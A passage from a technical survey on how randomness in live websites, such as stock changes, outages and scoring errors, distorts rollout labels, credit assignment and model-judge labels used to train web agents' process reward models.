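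In one pair, the agent has to choose 4 October 2026 as the departure date for a train. The original shows a pop-up calendar where the agent clicks on the day, while the variant has a plain date field where the agent must type the date in the expected format. Opening the field is correct in both, but an agent may be good at only one of the two actions that follow. In that case, the step value of opening the field depends on which control the page uses.

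Emelyanov and colleagues propose to measure how much the worth of an action depends on the layout. For each control, they would subtract the success rate on the variants from the success rate on the originals. WebPageBench does not yet provide this measurement, because the published results for the 24 combinations of model and agent program do not separate originals from variants. Each combination also ran the tasks only once. If a control has ten variants, one chance failure among them changes the difference by ten percentage points, so a reliable measurement will need repeated runs.

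### Keeping labels up to date

The easiest precaution is to store each label with its date, the page as it looked then, the visitor's country and the version of the agent. This requires little more than disk space, and Mind2Web takes up about 10 GB, including its stored pages. The date lets the developer re-test the oldest labels first or give them less weight in training, though it does not show whether a label has expired.

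Developers can also write labels that stay valid after small changes to a site. Pan and colleagues identify most milestones by the web address the agent reaches, since an address usually changes less often than the position of a button. This fails when the site changes its addresses. The mock sites in WebPageBench record an event such as "date selected" whichever control the agent used. Such a record is less likely to break in a redesign, but an outsider can't get one from a real shop. For tasks that expire because their dates have passed, Emelyanov and colleagues move all the dates forward together and rewrite the instruction to match. This takes almost no work on a mock site, but on a live site prices may differ on the new date or the train may be full.

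Re-testing takes more work. Pan and colleagues use a program that replays the recorded actions and reports any that no longer work, and a person then checks and repairs the task. Each repair took about half the human effort of the original annotation. Yuan and colleagues have a model carry out the stored solution in a browser and compare the final result with the expected answer. This check rejected 326 of 1,260 tasks. The websites were newly generated, so these failures came from existing defects rather than later changes to the sites.

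The re-test should also run from the same country as the original. In Pan and colleagues' tests, a GPT-3.5 agent reached 40.2% of the milestones when run from the United States and 23.6% when run from the United Kingdom. A developer could mistake this gap for drift.

When the recorded path has changed, a replay can't show whether the task is still possible, so a person or an agent has to look for a new path. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one pass through the 300 tasks of *Online-Mind2Web* cost from $171 with GPT-5 to $1,610 with Claude Sonnet 4, depending heavily on the program around the model. These agents completed only 42.3% and 39.3% of the tasks, so a failure was weak evidence that a task had expired. If 12% of tasks have expired and the agent completes 42% of the rest, fewer than one in five of its failures are due to expiry. Among tasks that it fails three times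 in a row, the share rises to 41% at best, and the runs cost three times as much. A stronger agent would make the test more informative.

Somebody must also judge whether each new run succeeded. OSU NLP, the group that maintains *Online-Mind2Web*, reports that its recommended model judge agrees with people on 85.7% of runs. The resulting 14.3% error rate is higher than the yearly expiry rate that Pan and colleagues found. The group also refers developers to a paid service where people review runs within a few days.

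Developers can easily remove a task once they know it has expired. Pan and colleagues deleted their seven expired tasks and re-annotated the eleven that had changed. But if developers only remove tasks, the remaining ones will increasingly come from websites that rarely change, and a PRM's training data will include few recent designs. Xue and colleagues promise to replace expired tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. In a training set, every replacement also needs new step labels.

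Continued training updates the agent itself as the software it uses changes. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, tested this on desktop programs, which they could change at will. A different version of LibreOffice, a different operating system or a lower screen resolution reduced the success rate by up to 51% in relative terms. Three rounds of training on the changed software then raised it by up to 145%. Even before any change, however, the two base agents solved only 6.5% and 15.3% of the spreadsheet tasks, so most tasks remained unsolved after the training.

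The method needs no human labels, but in each round GPT-5 has to write 256 new tasks and a smaller model has to judge the runs. Starting the environments takes 5 to 10 minutes at every training step, which would add 6 to 12 hours of waiting to a 75-step round. Xue and colleagues avoid most of this wait by starting the next environments while the model is still updating. New tasks in each round seem to be necessary. On a presentation program, an agent trained only on the first round's tasks fell from 34.2% to 32.6%, while one given new tasks each round rose to 40.7%.

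Ishmam and Marino reduce the human work by having a person refine a written plan for each goal on just one version of a site. A stronger model then follows the plan on all six versions. This produced successful runs for 757 of 768 training tasks. When a site changes, the developer can keep the plan and only needs to generate new runs, unless the redesign has made the plan impossible to follow.

Training on a new version can make an agent worse on the old one, which matters if both remain in use. Ishmam and Marino saw this when they trained agents on version 6 and then on version 1. Xue and colleagues report no catastrophic forgetting, meaning no collapse on earlier software, but their results show some loss. An agent trained on the presentation program solved 40.7% of its tasks, up from 31.1% before training. An agent that then trained on a mathematics program and a spreadsheet solved 33.9%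 of the presentation tasks, keeping less than a third of the original gain.

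## How randomness in the environment enters rollout labels

A rollout label can already be wrong when a developer makes it, before the site changes. If all the rollouts that start from the click on the cheapest charger run within the same minute, the label depends mostly on whether the charger was in stock during that minute.

### The variance of a rollout label

Suppose the developer runs $K$ rollouts in each of $M$ independent environment draws. Let $q_e$ be the chance of success after the action in draw $e$. The step value $Q$ is the average of $q_e$ over all possible draws, and the label $\hat{Q}$ is the share of successes among the $MK$ rollouts.

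The between-draw variance $B$ is the spread of $q_e$ from one draw to the next. The within-draw variance $W$ is the average spread of outcomes inside a single draw:

$$B = \mathrm{Var}_e(q_e), \qquad W = \mathbb{E}_e\big[q_e(1-q_e)\big].$$

Inside one draw, the share of successes among $K$ rollouts has mean $q_e$ and variance $q_e(1-q_e)/K$. Since $q_e$ itself varies between draws, the total variance of that share is $B + W/K$. Averaging over $M$ independent draws divides this by $M$:

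$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Q}) = \frac{B}{M} + \frac{W}{MK}.$$

More rollouts per draw shrink only the second term. The two variances also have a fixed sum, because the average of $q_e^2$ cancels out:

$$B + W = \big(\mathbb{E}[q_e^2] - Q^2\big) + \big(Q - \mathbb{E}[q_e^2]\big) = Q(1-Q).$$

In the charger example, $q_e$ is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. Both values lie 0.4 from the average, so $B = 0.4^2 = 0.16$. The within-draw variance is $W = 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and the sum is 0.25, as it should be for $Q = 0.5$. Here is what 16 rollouts achieve:

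| Draws | Rollouts in each draw | Standard deviation of the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.125 |

With a single draw, even a million rollouts would leave a standard deviation of 0.40. The best split between $M$ and $K$ depends on the resources a new draw requires.

The developer can't see this problem in the results. If the charger is in stock, about 14 of the 16 rollouts succeed, and the usual formula for the standard error of a share gives about 0.08, when the real standard deviation is five times that. The formula assumes independent rollouts, so agreement among them lowers its estimate of the error.

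Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, a study of a tool-using agent trained under random faults, expresses the same loss as an effective sample size. Let $\lambda = B/(B+W)$ be the environment's share of the variance. Then $G$ rollouts that share one draw are worth only

$$\frac{G}{1+(G-1)\lambda}$$

independent ones. For the charger, $\lambda$ is 0.64, so 16 rollouts in one draw are worth about 1.5.

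Whether each rollout counts as a new draw depends on the source of the variation. Sixteen rollouts spread over one afternoon could give 16 draws of network conditions but only one of stock levels.

### How much of the variance the environment causes

No published study seems to have measured what share of step labels flip because of randomness in the environment alone. Such a study would have to run the same agent from the same step many times, under many known draws of the environment's randomness, and repeat this for every step of a run.

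Sakib comes closest, but uses the results of whole runs. The agent is a 2-billion-parameter model working in a simulated back office, with 13 tools for actions such as looking up customers, cancelling orders and reserving stock. The simulator injects faults into a quarter of the eligible tool calls. These include temporary errors, rate limits, outdated answers, truncated lists, and outages that last until the run ends. For each of 16 tasks, Sakib fixed eight sets of faults and ran the agent eight times under each, which is enough to estimate $B$ and $W$ separately.

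Across six training runs, the environment's share of the variance rose from 0.33–0.38 at the start to 0.44–0.53 at the end. By the formula above, eight rollouts in one draw would be equivalent to a little over two independent rollouts before training and a little under two after it.

The rise makes sense if training makes an agent more consistent, because the outages continue no matter how well it works. In the charger example, an agent that succeeded with probability 0.99 when the charger was in stock and 0.01 when it was sold out would have a $\lambda$ of 0.96. If developers keep running all their rollouts in one draw, the environment may therefore account for more of the error in their labels as their agents improve.

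However, these shares are weak evidence about real websites, because Sakib tuned the simulator until faults mattered. In its first version, the environment's share was 0.03. With eight draws and eight runs per draw, the estimation method gives about that share even when the environment has no effect. That version also had defects, such as test tasks with saturated results. The later results show that frequent faults can cause a third to a half of the variance in whole-run results. On a stable, well-run site, the share could be close to zero.

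Sakib also ran an experiment in which the noise came from the scoring program, which marked a correct final state as a failure with probability 0.1. The training method compares eight runs of the same task with each other, so it should find no difference among eight correct runs. But the scoring errors created false differences in 2,080 of 3,726 such groups (55.8%). If one run is marked as a failure, it gets a score of −2.47 and the other seven get +0.35 each. How often these false differences occur depends on the error rate, which Sakib set at 0.1, and nobody knows that rate for the checks developers run on live sites.

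Sharing a draw can make a comparison more precise, even though it makes an estimate of one value less precise. If two rollouts get independent draws, the difference between their results has variance $2(B+W)$. If they share a draw, the variance is $2W$, because a sold-out charger or a slow network affects both rollouts. In the charger example, sharing the draw reduces the variance from 0.50 to 0.18.

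Sharing a draw removes only the luck that affects both actions equally. Suppose another action succeeds with probability 0.6 in every draw, perhaps because it lists only chargers that are available. It is better than the click, whose average value is 0.5. But when the charger is in stock, the click's success probability is 0.9, so a comparison within one shared draw will favour the wrong action half the time. A shared draw can also produce identical results, which leave nothing to compare. In Sakib's training runs with tool faults, 52 to 54% of the groups that shared a draw had eight identical results, compared with about 13% of the groups with independent draws.

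### Thresholds on small differences

Many methods don't use a rollout label as it stands. They compare two labels and act if the difference exceeds a threshold.

*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of rollout labels for agents. The agent follows an expert's run up to some step and then chooses its own action. A fixed copy of the agent completes the task five times after the expert's action and five times after the agent's own. The agent learns to prefer the expert's action if that action's average reward is higher by more than a threshold and the agent's run ended worse than the expert's. The threshold was 0.5 in ALFWorld (a text game about household chores), 0.1 in a database task, and 0.01 in WebShop (a simulated shop).

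Xiong and colleagues checked these comparisons in WebShop, where a hand-written rule can score the page each action leads to. With a threshold of 0.35, the rollouts ranked the two actions in the same order as the rule in up to 82% of pairs. At least 18% of pairs therefore disagreed, even though a simulated shop varies much less than a live one. Some of the disagreements may come from errors in the rule, which is also a heuristic.

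Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, applied a threshold to consecutive steps of one run. They wanted to train an agent only on the critical steps of expert runs. Their main method has GPT-4o pick those steps, but as a check they also picked them by value. They ran five rollouts from each step, averaged the final rewards, and called a step critical if the estimated value changed by more than 0.1 from one step to the next. (Their appendix adds a discounted sum over later steps. The calculation below uses the plain average that the main text describes.)

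Five rollouts that each succeed or fail can only give a share of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The smallest possible change is 0.2, so a threshold of 0.1 doesn't filter out anything. Suppose two consecutive states both have a value of 0.5 and all ten rollouts are independent. The two estimates are equal with probability

$$\binom{10}{5}\Big/2^{10} = \frac{252}{1024} \approx 0.25.$$

With five rollouts per state and a true success rate of 0.5, the rule finds a critical step where nothing changed in 75% of cases, or 38% if only increases count. Using 50 rollouts per state would still give a false alarm 27% of the time. A success rate of 0.5 is the worst case, but at 0.9 the estimates from five rollouts still differ 54% of the time.

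An agent's own randomness would cause this error even on a frozen site, but a live site makes the false changes larger. Suppose the charger's stock is drawn once for each state and shared by that state's five rollouts. The estimates then differ by 0.6 or more in 47% of cases, compared with 11% when all ten rollouts are independent. A threshold of 0.5, like the one for ALFWorld, would remove most of the false alarms caused by sampling but leave many of those caused by the environment. Running more rollouts with the same two draws would not help, because half the time one state would get a label near 0.9 and the other a label near 0.1.

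In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the estimates were often 0 at the early steps and 1 at the later ones, so the rule found only a few critical steps. Agents trained on those steps did about as well as agents trained on GPT-4o's choices, scoring 78.6 against 78.9 in the grid game BabyAI and 60.0 each on weather questions. This is weak evidence that the labels were good, because the weather test has only 20 questions and the final score may not depend much on which steps a developer picks. Across all ten environments used for training, agents trained on a random 30% of the steps scored 59.9, while those trained on every step scored 60.5.

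### Labels that need only one success

The hard rule gives a step the label 1 if any of its rollouts succeeds. Suppose the agent clicks the second-cheapest charger, which is a mistake, and a discount makes it the cheapest in 10% of runs. With eight independent draws, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57,$$

so the rule marks the wrong click as good more often than not. With 16 rollouts the chance is 81%, and with 32 it is 97%. For an average, more rollouts in fresh draws bring the label closer to the truth. Here they make the wrong label more likely.

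If the discount lasts all day and the eight rollouts run within an hour, they share a draw, and the wrong click gets the label 1 in only 10% of cases. But sharing a draw makes the correct click more likely to be mislabeled. The cheapest charger is sold out half the time, and then all eight rollouts fail with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%. The correct click therefore gets the label 0 in about 22% of cases, compared with one in 256 when each rollout has its own draw.

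The hard rule performs poorly even without an environment. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared its labels with human labels for steps in mathematical solutions, using seven models to complete the rollouts. The two sets of labels agreed on 61 to 67% of steps. Xie and colleagues explain that a wrong step can get a good label because the model corrects it later, and a correct step can get a bad label because the model makes a mistake afterwards.

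Xie and colleagues have a language model read each successful rollout and count the rollout as a failure when labeling any step that a later step had to fix. This raised agreement with human labels to 67–71%. On a shopping site, the check could catch a rollout in which the agent goes back and chooses the right charger, but it would miss one that succeeds because of a discount, since no later step corrects anything.

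### Faults that end the run

Some faults leave the agent with no way to continue, such as a crashed browser, a blocked address or an expired login that the agent can't renew. Suppose such a fault strikes with probability $h$ at every step, and a run has $n$ steps left. If the chance of success without faults is $V_0$, the actual chance is

$$V = V_0(1-h)^n.$$

With a per-step fault probability of $h = 0.02$, the success rate is 67% of its fault-free value when 20 steps are left, 82% when ten are left, and 98% when one is left. An agent that does everything right will therefore get lower labels at the start of a run than at the end. A PRM trained on such labels could learn to score checkout pages higher than search pages, whatever the agent does on them.

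Some methods, such as Xi and colleagues' *AgentPRM*, reward an action by how much it raises the chance of success. Under this rule, a step can be rewarded just because no fault occurred. In the example above with $V_0 = 1$, each step without a fault raises the value by 0.014 to 0.02, which adds up to 0.33 over the 20 steps. When a fault occurs, the value drops to zero, and on average these drops cancel the gains. But if a developer counts crashed rollouts as failures when estimating the values and then deletes crashed runs from the training data, the drops disappear, and every remaining step keeps a small bonus unrelated to the quality of its action.

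These faults also lower the labels of careful actions. If checking the seller's page takes four extra steps, the agent gets through them without a fault with probability $0.98^4$, or 92%. The check will therefore get a lower label than buying straight away unless it raises the chance of success by more than 8% in relative terms. That is fair if users will meet the same faults, but it is a mistake if the faults come from overloaded browsers in the developer's own training system.

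The 2% here is only an illustration. In Sakib's simulator, about 3% of tool calls start an outage in which the same request fails until the run ends. At that rate, a task that needs six or seven calls would meet an outage in somewhat under a fifth of runs. The 3% is also a design choice, and the rate on live websites is unknown.

A slope in the labels doesn't prove that the environment caused it, because an agent that makes a fatal mistake of its own at 2% of steps produces the same slope. A similar effect may explain the zeros and ones that Chen and colleagues saw in *ATLAS*, although they attribute the pattern to having too few rollouts.

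### Restarting from the same state

All of these calculations assume that every rollout for a step starts from the same state, which is often easy to arrange in a simulator. *AgentRM* (2025), for example, builds a tree of states for tasks in WebShop, ALFWorld and a science game, and uses rollouts to estimate the expected reward from each state. But Chen and colleagues had to leave some simulated environments out of their experiment because resetting them draws a new goal, so a rollout after the reset would be for a different task.

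For programs that run on the developer's own computer, a virtual machine can save and restore nearly everything. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, used this method on 360 desktop tasks. At each step they tried three candidate actions, up to three steps ahead, and reset the machine before each attempt. In completed tasks, fewer than 1% of the states seen in these trials differed from what the agent saw when it then acted for real. Most of the differences were in the colours or advertisements of web pages and would not have required the agent to act differently.

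That result is encouraging for desktop software, but it probably understates the problem for online shops. Nguyen and colleagues left out nine tasks that needed a login for an online service or ran into bot detection. They also looked only a few steps ahead, so there was little time for anything outside the machine to change. Restoring a virtual machine also doesn't reset anything on the shop's servers, including the stock count.

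Even a perfect restart can give the wrong label if the state was saved too late. A developer who controls the whole shop, including its database, might save everything just after the agent clicks the cheapest offer. The saved copy already contains the stock count, so all rollouts from it share one draw. To estimate the true value of 0.5, the developer has to restart from before the click and draw a new stock count each time.

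To start rollouts from a recorded step on a live site, the developer usually has to reopen the starting page and repeat the actions that led to that step. This works if transitions are deterministic, as *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) assumes. But on a real shopping site, the recorded click on the third search result may open a different product. If nobody notices, the rollouts start from the wrong page, and the developer labels the original step with their success rate.

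Replaying also exposes the earlier steps to faults. Suppose a run has 20 steps and each one, replayed or new, has a 0.02 probability of a fatal fault. To label a step, the developer replays the run through that step and the agent continues from there, so every rollout has 20 steps in total. If failed replays count as failed rollouts, every label is 67% of its fault-free value. All of these labels are too low, and the error is largest near the end of the run. The label for step 19 should be 98% of its fault-free value, because only one step follows it. The developer can avoid this error by discarding failed replays, but then about a third of the attempts to label step 19 are wasted.

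Dihan and colleagues' *WebOperator* returns to an earlier page more carefully. It jumps to the nearest page that has its own address and stays the same when reloaded, then repeats only the actions that came after it. It does this in a separate browser tab and, before each action, compares the page with the copy it stored on the first visit. If they differ, it abandons the attempt. For rollout labels, such a check would detect a wrong product page, but not a change in stock that the page doesn't show.

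Dihan and colleagues tested these ideas on 155 WebArena tasks. The agent solved 54.8% of the tasks without returning to earlier pages, 51.6% with a plain tree search added, and 60.0% with the complete system. These differences are small. The drop was five tasks, and testing the return path in a separate tab accounted for only two of the tasks the complete system gained. WebArena's sites are also self-hosted and change much less than live ones. Dihan and colleagues expect that returning to an earlier page may always fail on sites that change a lot.

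After some actions, such as submitting an order, deleting an item or logging out, an agent can't return to an earlier state. *WebOperator* detects these actions partly from the browser's network traffic, because requests that send or delete data, unlike those that only fetch a page, usually change something on the server. After such an action, the agent treats all earlier pages as lost and continues its search from the current page. A developer labeling a click on "place order" can't restore the shop to its state before the click, and each repeated run would place another order, so the original run usually provides the only outcome for that step.

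## When one run's outcome is credited to its actions

Much reinforcement learning uses only one outcome per run, even where a developer could repeat the steps, and assigns that success or failure to every step. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. In the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) points out that one wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. An outage that makes a run fail also penalizes every action in it, even though all of them may have been correct.

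### Judging before and after the fact

A developer can judge an action by what the agent knew when it acted, or by how the run turned out. The click on the cheapest charger is worth 0.5 by the first standard, because the page doesn't show whether the charger is in stock. By the second, it is worth 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed.

The step value is the expected outcome before the result is known. A single outcome is an unbiased but noisy estimate of it. For the click, the outcome's standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5$, as large as the step value.

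The argument for judging before the fact is that an agent can only act on what it sees. A filter that lists only available chargers has a success rate of 0.6 in every draw and is a better choice than the click. But the click looks better if its label is 0.9, from a day when the charger was in stock. The agent can't choose to click only on such days, because the page looks the same when the charger is out of stock.

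An advantage of judging after the fact is that nobody has to know what the agent should have expected. A judge who assumes that listed offers are nearly always in stock might rate the click at 0.9, and only the outcomes would reveal the mistake. Outcomes can also reveal a clue that the judge overlooked, such as a small-print line about a six-week delivery. If clicks on pages with that line keep failing, a model trained on the outcomes can learn to avoid those clicks.

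So the better training target is an action's expected value before its outcome is known, but developers need outcomes to estimate that value. Problems arise when they use a single outcome to label every action in a run.

### Four equally good runs

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method for language models, runs each task several times and compares the results. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how it gives every action in a run the same score, called an advantage:

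$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the outcome of run $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcomes in the group. Training makes actions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

Suppose four runs are equally good, but one of them meets an outage. The outcomes are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each action in the unlucky run gets

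$$\frac{0 - 0.75}{0.433} = -1.73,$$

and each action in the other three runs gets $0.25/0.433 = +0.58$. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives −1.5 and +0.5.)

When all four runs take the same action on the same page, the scores add up to zero and the updates roughly cancel. The harm comes from choices that differ between runs. If only the unlucky run opened the seller's page to check the delivery time, that sensible click gets a score of −1.73, and no other run offsets it.

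This penalty grows with group size. With one failure among $G$ runs, the failed run scores $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −3.87 for sixteen runs. False differences also become more frequent in larger groups. If each run independently meets an outage with probability 0.1, then 34% of groups of four flawless runs contain both successes and failures. For groups of eight, this rises to 57%, close to what Sakib found for scoring errors at the same rate.

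If outages occur regardless of what the agent does, these errors are noise rather than bias. A good action is no more likely than a bad one to be in a run with an outage, so the false penalties and rewards average out over many groups. They don't average out for an action that makes the run longer, because a longer run is exposed to more faults. A developer who can recognise an outage may be able to remove the affected run before computing the scores.

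Comparing individual steps does not solve the problem either. The GiGPO method finds steps at which several runs had the same observation and compares the rewards that followed. In the example, all four runs begin on the same page, and their rewards are again 1, 1, 1 and 0. Apart from a discount for later rewards, the first actions get the same −1.73 and +0.58 as before. The comparison can show which of two actions on a page tends to work better, but it can't show whether a failure came from a bad action or an outage.

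Step comparisons can still be useful in a stable environment. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested mixtures of run-level and step-level scores in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Run-level scores alone led to 85.9% success, step-level scores alone to 84.6%, and the best fixed mixture to 93.1%. A variable mixture, which gave the step-level score more weight where the model's response was unusually improbable, reached 96.9%, but that result comes from one trained model at its best checkpoint. ALFWorld also has no outages or other shoppers, so the experiment doesn't show which score is less affected by luck.

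### Learning on live websites

Noise that averages out slows training but doesn't necessarily prevent it. In *RiskWebWorld*, the benchmark of merchant and product checks on live websites, Chen and colleagues trained two small models by reinforcement learning. The success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 20.2% to 36.4%, and that of Kimi-VL-A3B from 12.2% to 20.0%. With a shorter prompt, the gains were 13.8 and 8.3 percentage points, respectively.

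These results are good evidence that CAPTCHAs, pop-ups and slow pages don't stop a small model from improving. But Chen and colleagues call their study preliminary, and its main text compares the models only before and after training, so the results aren't evidence that run-level advantages overcome the randomness of the websites. To test that, a developer would have to train the same model with a different credit rule, or on frozen copies of the sites.

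The gains may also come from correcting errors that are easy to learn from. Chen and colleagues found that small models often choose the wrong type of action or give it invalid arguments. Such an action fails whatever the website does, so even a noisy outcome can reveal the mistake. Choosing between two sensible actions is harder to learn. The filter and the click differ in value by only 0.1, so it takes about 50 runs of each, with independent draws, for the difference to be as large as its standard error.

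### Looking back from the outcome

Some methods look back from the end of a run to infer which actions mattered. Hindsight credit assignment, one of several such methods that Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, compare, measures how much more likely an action becomes once a later result is known:

$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{later result})}{P(a \mid s)}.$$

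A ratio above 1 means that the action occurs more often in runs with that result than in all runs. Suppose the agent uses the click and the filter equally often. Over many days, 45% of the successful runs contain the click, so its ratio for success is 0.91 and the filter's is 1.09, which ranks them correctly. But if all the runs take place while the charger is in stock, 60% of the successful runs contain the click, so its ratio rises to 1.2 and the method rewards the agent for the charger being in stock.

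Methods that aim for a particular score can reward luck even with unlimited data. A Decision Transformer, for example, learns from past runs to choose actions given the score it should still achieve. Suppose a run scores 1 for buying the cheapest charger, 0.7 for the second-cheapest and 0 for buying nothing. The second-cheapest is always available, the cheapest is available half the time, and the agent makes no mistakes at checkout. If the developer asks for a score of 1, the model will click the cheapest offer, because no run that bought the second-cheapest scored 1. It will average 0.5, although buying the second-cheapest would have scored 0.7 every time.

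RUDDER trains a model to predict a run's final score and credits each step with the change in that prediction. When a page shows that the charger is in stock, the next action gets credit for that luck, as it does under the formula in *AgentPRM*.

In 2021, Mesnard and colleagues proposed counterfactual credit assignment, a method for removing luck from the comparison. It learns a summary of what happened later in the run and subtracts the average outcome of runs with the same summary. According to Li and colleagues, the summary must carry no information about which action the agent took.

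In the charger example, the summary could be the stock level, if every recorded run shows it. When the charger is in stock, the click and the filter together average 0.75, so the click's average credit is $0.9 - 0.75 = +0.15$. When it is sold out, they average 0.35, and the click's average credit is $0.1 - 0.35 = -0.25$. The average over both cases is −0.05, which equals the click's value of 0.5 minus the overall average of 0.55. The subtraction also reduces the variance of the click's credit from 0.25 to 0.13.

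The restriction on the summary matters because some later pages reveal which action the agent took. If the summary included a page that only the click can open, the method would compare the click only with other instances of the same click, and the click's average credit would be zero, however good or bad it was.

No method can recover credit from a log that leaves out too much. Zhang proves this with an example that also works for the charger. Suppose the recorded runs come from people who saw a stock badge that the log omits. They bought the cheapest charger when the badge was present and the second-cheapest when it wasn't, and they always succeeded. The cheapest might work every time and the second-cheapest only without the badge, or the second-cheapest might work every time and the cheapest only with the badge. Both possibilities fit the log, so no method can tell from it which action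 is better on average. Zhang also shows that restoring the same state and running both actions from it gives an unbiased estimate of their difference, provided that everything after the action follows the same rules.

### Skill and luck in one experiment

Li and colleagues tested whether credit methods can separate skill from luck in an artificial task with 100 steps and two possible actions per step. The first action chooses between a skill branch and a luck branch. On the skill branch, the final action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, the agent gets a reward at step 2 with probability one half, whatever it does. An agent that has learned the right final action should choose the skill branch, where it earns about twice as much on average.

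Their own method replays a recorded run with some of the actions replaced. The replay reuses the recorded random events while it stays on the recorded path and draws new ones where the path changes. The change in the final score is the joint effect of the replaced actions. The method divides this effect among them using Shapley values, which average the effect of replacing each action over every possible order of replacement.

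Li and colleagues compared this method with ten others, adding random noise to the rewards. Their text gives noise levels (standard deviations) of 0 and 3, but the results caption lists 0, 3, 10, 30 and 100. They trained each method 50 times at each noise level, for up to 3,000 episodes each time. A method succeeded if the agent chose the best action with probability above 0.9 wherever its choice mattered, for 200 episodes in a row.

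Without noise, several older methods did at least as well as the new one. Hindsight credit assignment failed because both branches end in the same final observation, so that observation can't be used to tell them apart. At a noise level of 3, the new method did best. REINFORCE and PPO, standard algorithms that learn from rewards without replay, failed.

The noise was so damaging because it was much larger than the difference between the two branches. If every step's reward carries noise with a standard deviation of 3, a run's total has a standard deviation of about 29, while the best play on one branch earns only about 0.5 more than the best play on the other. Someone comparing raw totals would need more than 6,000 runs of each branch to bring the standard error down to the size of that difference. The replay avoids much of this noise for the actions between the first and the last, because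 replacing one of them leaves the rest of the run unchanged and the recorded noise cancels.

However, the credit this method gives an action still depends on how the run turned out. Consider a two-step version in which the agent acts at random and the luck branch gives any reward immediately. By Li and colleagues' formula, the first action gets a credit of 0.125 in a run that wins on the skill branch and 0.25 in a run that wins on the luck branch. Choosing the luck branch gets −0.25 when that branch gives no reward, so its credit averages zero. That average is correct because an agent acting at random wins half the time on either branch.

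Li and colleagues prove that their credit changes the agent in the same direction, on average, as the raw outcome would, but with lower variance. A developer with enough independent runs of a web agent could therefore get the same average update from raw outcomes alone.

The method would be hard to use on a live shop because it needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Li and colleagues also assume that chance events are independent across different states and actions. A stock count violates this assumption, because the same count determines whether the click works and whether the filter lists the charger. The method also at least doubles the number of steps in each training episode, and the tests covered only small artificial tasks.

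### Simple credit in a noisy market

A trading experiment had the opposite result, with the simplest credit rule doing best. In *AEL*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) kept a language model fixed and adapted the program around it, mainly by learning which way of retrieving past experience worked best. The agent divided money among ten stocks in 208 episodes (140 for training, 40 for validation and 28 for testing).

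Xu and colleagues compared three rules for assigning credit after each training episode. Uniform credit assigned the whole outcome to the retrieval method the agent had used. Of the two finer rules, one combined several attribution techniques, including counterfactual comparisons and Shapley values, and the other used a language model to assign the credit. They measured success by the Sharpe ratio (return divided by its volatility), which was 2.13 with uniform credit, 1.04 with the combined rule and 1.49 with the language model rule (1.37 elsewhere in the paper). They conclude that detailed credit added more noise than useful information.

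This is only weak evidence about step labels. The experiment gave credit to parts of the agent's program over many episodes, not to actions within one run. Results also varied widely across the five random seeds. For example, an advantage of 0.45 over a simpler version of the system had a p-value of 0.38. All eight changes Xu and colleagues made to their standard system lowered its score, which could mean they had tuned the system around uniform credit.

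Still, the explanation is plausible and compatible with the skill-versus-luck experiment. Li and colleagues' replays generate new evidence about what would have happened after a different action. A rule that only divides up a recorded outcome adds no such evidence and requires estimating more quantities from the same noisy data. A developer who can't replay a shop may therefore do better by giving every action the same score and collecting more runs than by guessing which click deserved the credit.

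## Judges that see only part of the state

A developer who can't replay a run on a shopping site can still have a model judge each recorded step, which avoids much of the randomness of rollouts. But the judge can read only what the original run stored, which rarely includes everything that determined the outcome.

### What goes into a judge label

Suppose the agent has just clicked "add to basket". The software running the agent stores the click, a screenshot, the page's address and its accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's headings, buttons, links and fields. It then gives the judge a prompt containing the task, some of these records and often the agent's own reasoning. The judge has to infer from this prompt what the click did and whether that helps with the task.

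Full pages are long, so developers leave most of them out of what a judge sees. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares several judges of whole runs. AER reads all the agent's thoughts and actions but only the final page, as a screenshot or a written caption. NNetNav reads a language model's summaries of what changed from each page to the next. The paper's own judge gets the final screenshot or the final accessibility tree.

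A judge can't see the website's database, most cookies, or any request that the server hasn't answered yet. A screenshot also omits anything below the visible area. The accessibility tree may include that text, but it omits information shown only in images. In *WEB-SHEPHERD*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the tree and the screenshot together as a partial view of the true state.

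A judge needs evidence from after a click to establish what the click did, but not to rate the agent's decision to click. If the judge sees that the next page shows "sold out", it may mark down a sensible click.

### Pages that mislead a judge

A screenshot taken too early can mislead a judge as well as an agent. Suppose an agent is buying a charger, and the software takes a screenshot one second after the click on "add to basket", but the shop needs two seconds to respond. The basket looks empty, so the judge marks the click as a failure, and the agent clicks again. If the next screenshot shows one charger because the second request is still under way, the judge will probably mark the second click as a good recovery, although it will add an unwanted second charger. A longer wait before each screenshot would prevent both errors.

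A form can look saved when it isn't, and waiting doesn't always reveal the problem. Some sites display a new value as soon as the user presses "save" and send it to the server in the background. Suppose the agent enters a new delivery address, the page shows it, and the server then rejects the postcode. If the error message appears outside the visible area, the judge has good reason to label the step a success. It will probably label "place order" a success too, even though the order goes to the old address. Reloading the page would have revealed the problem, but the agent didn't reload it during the run.

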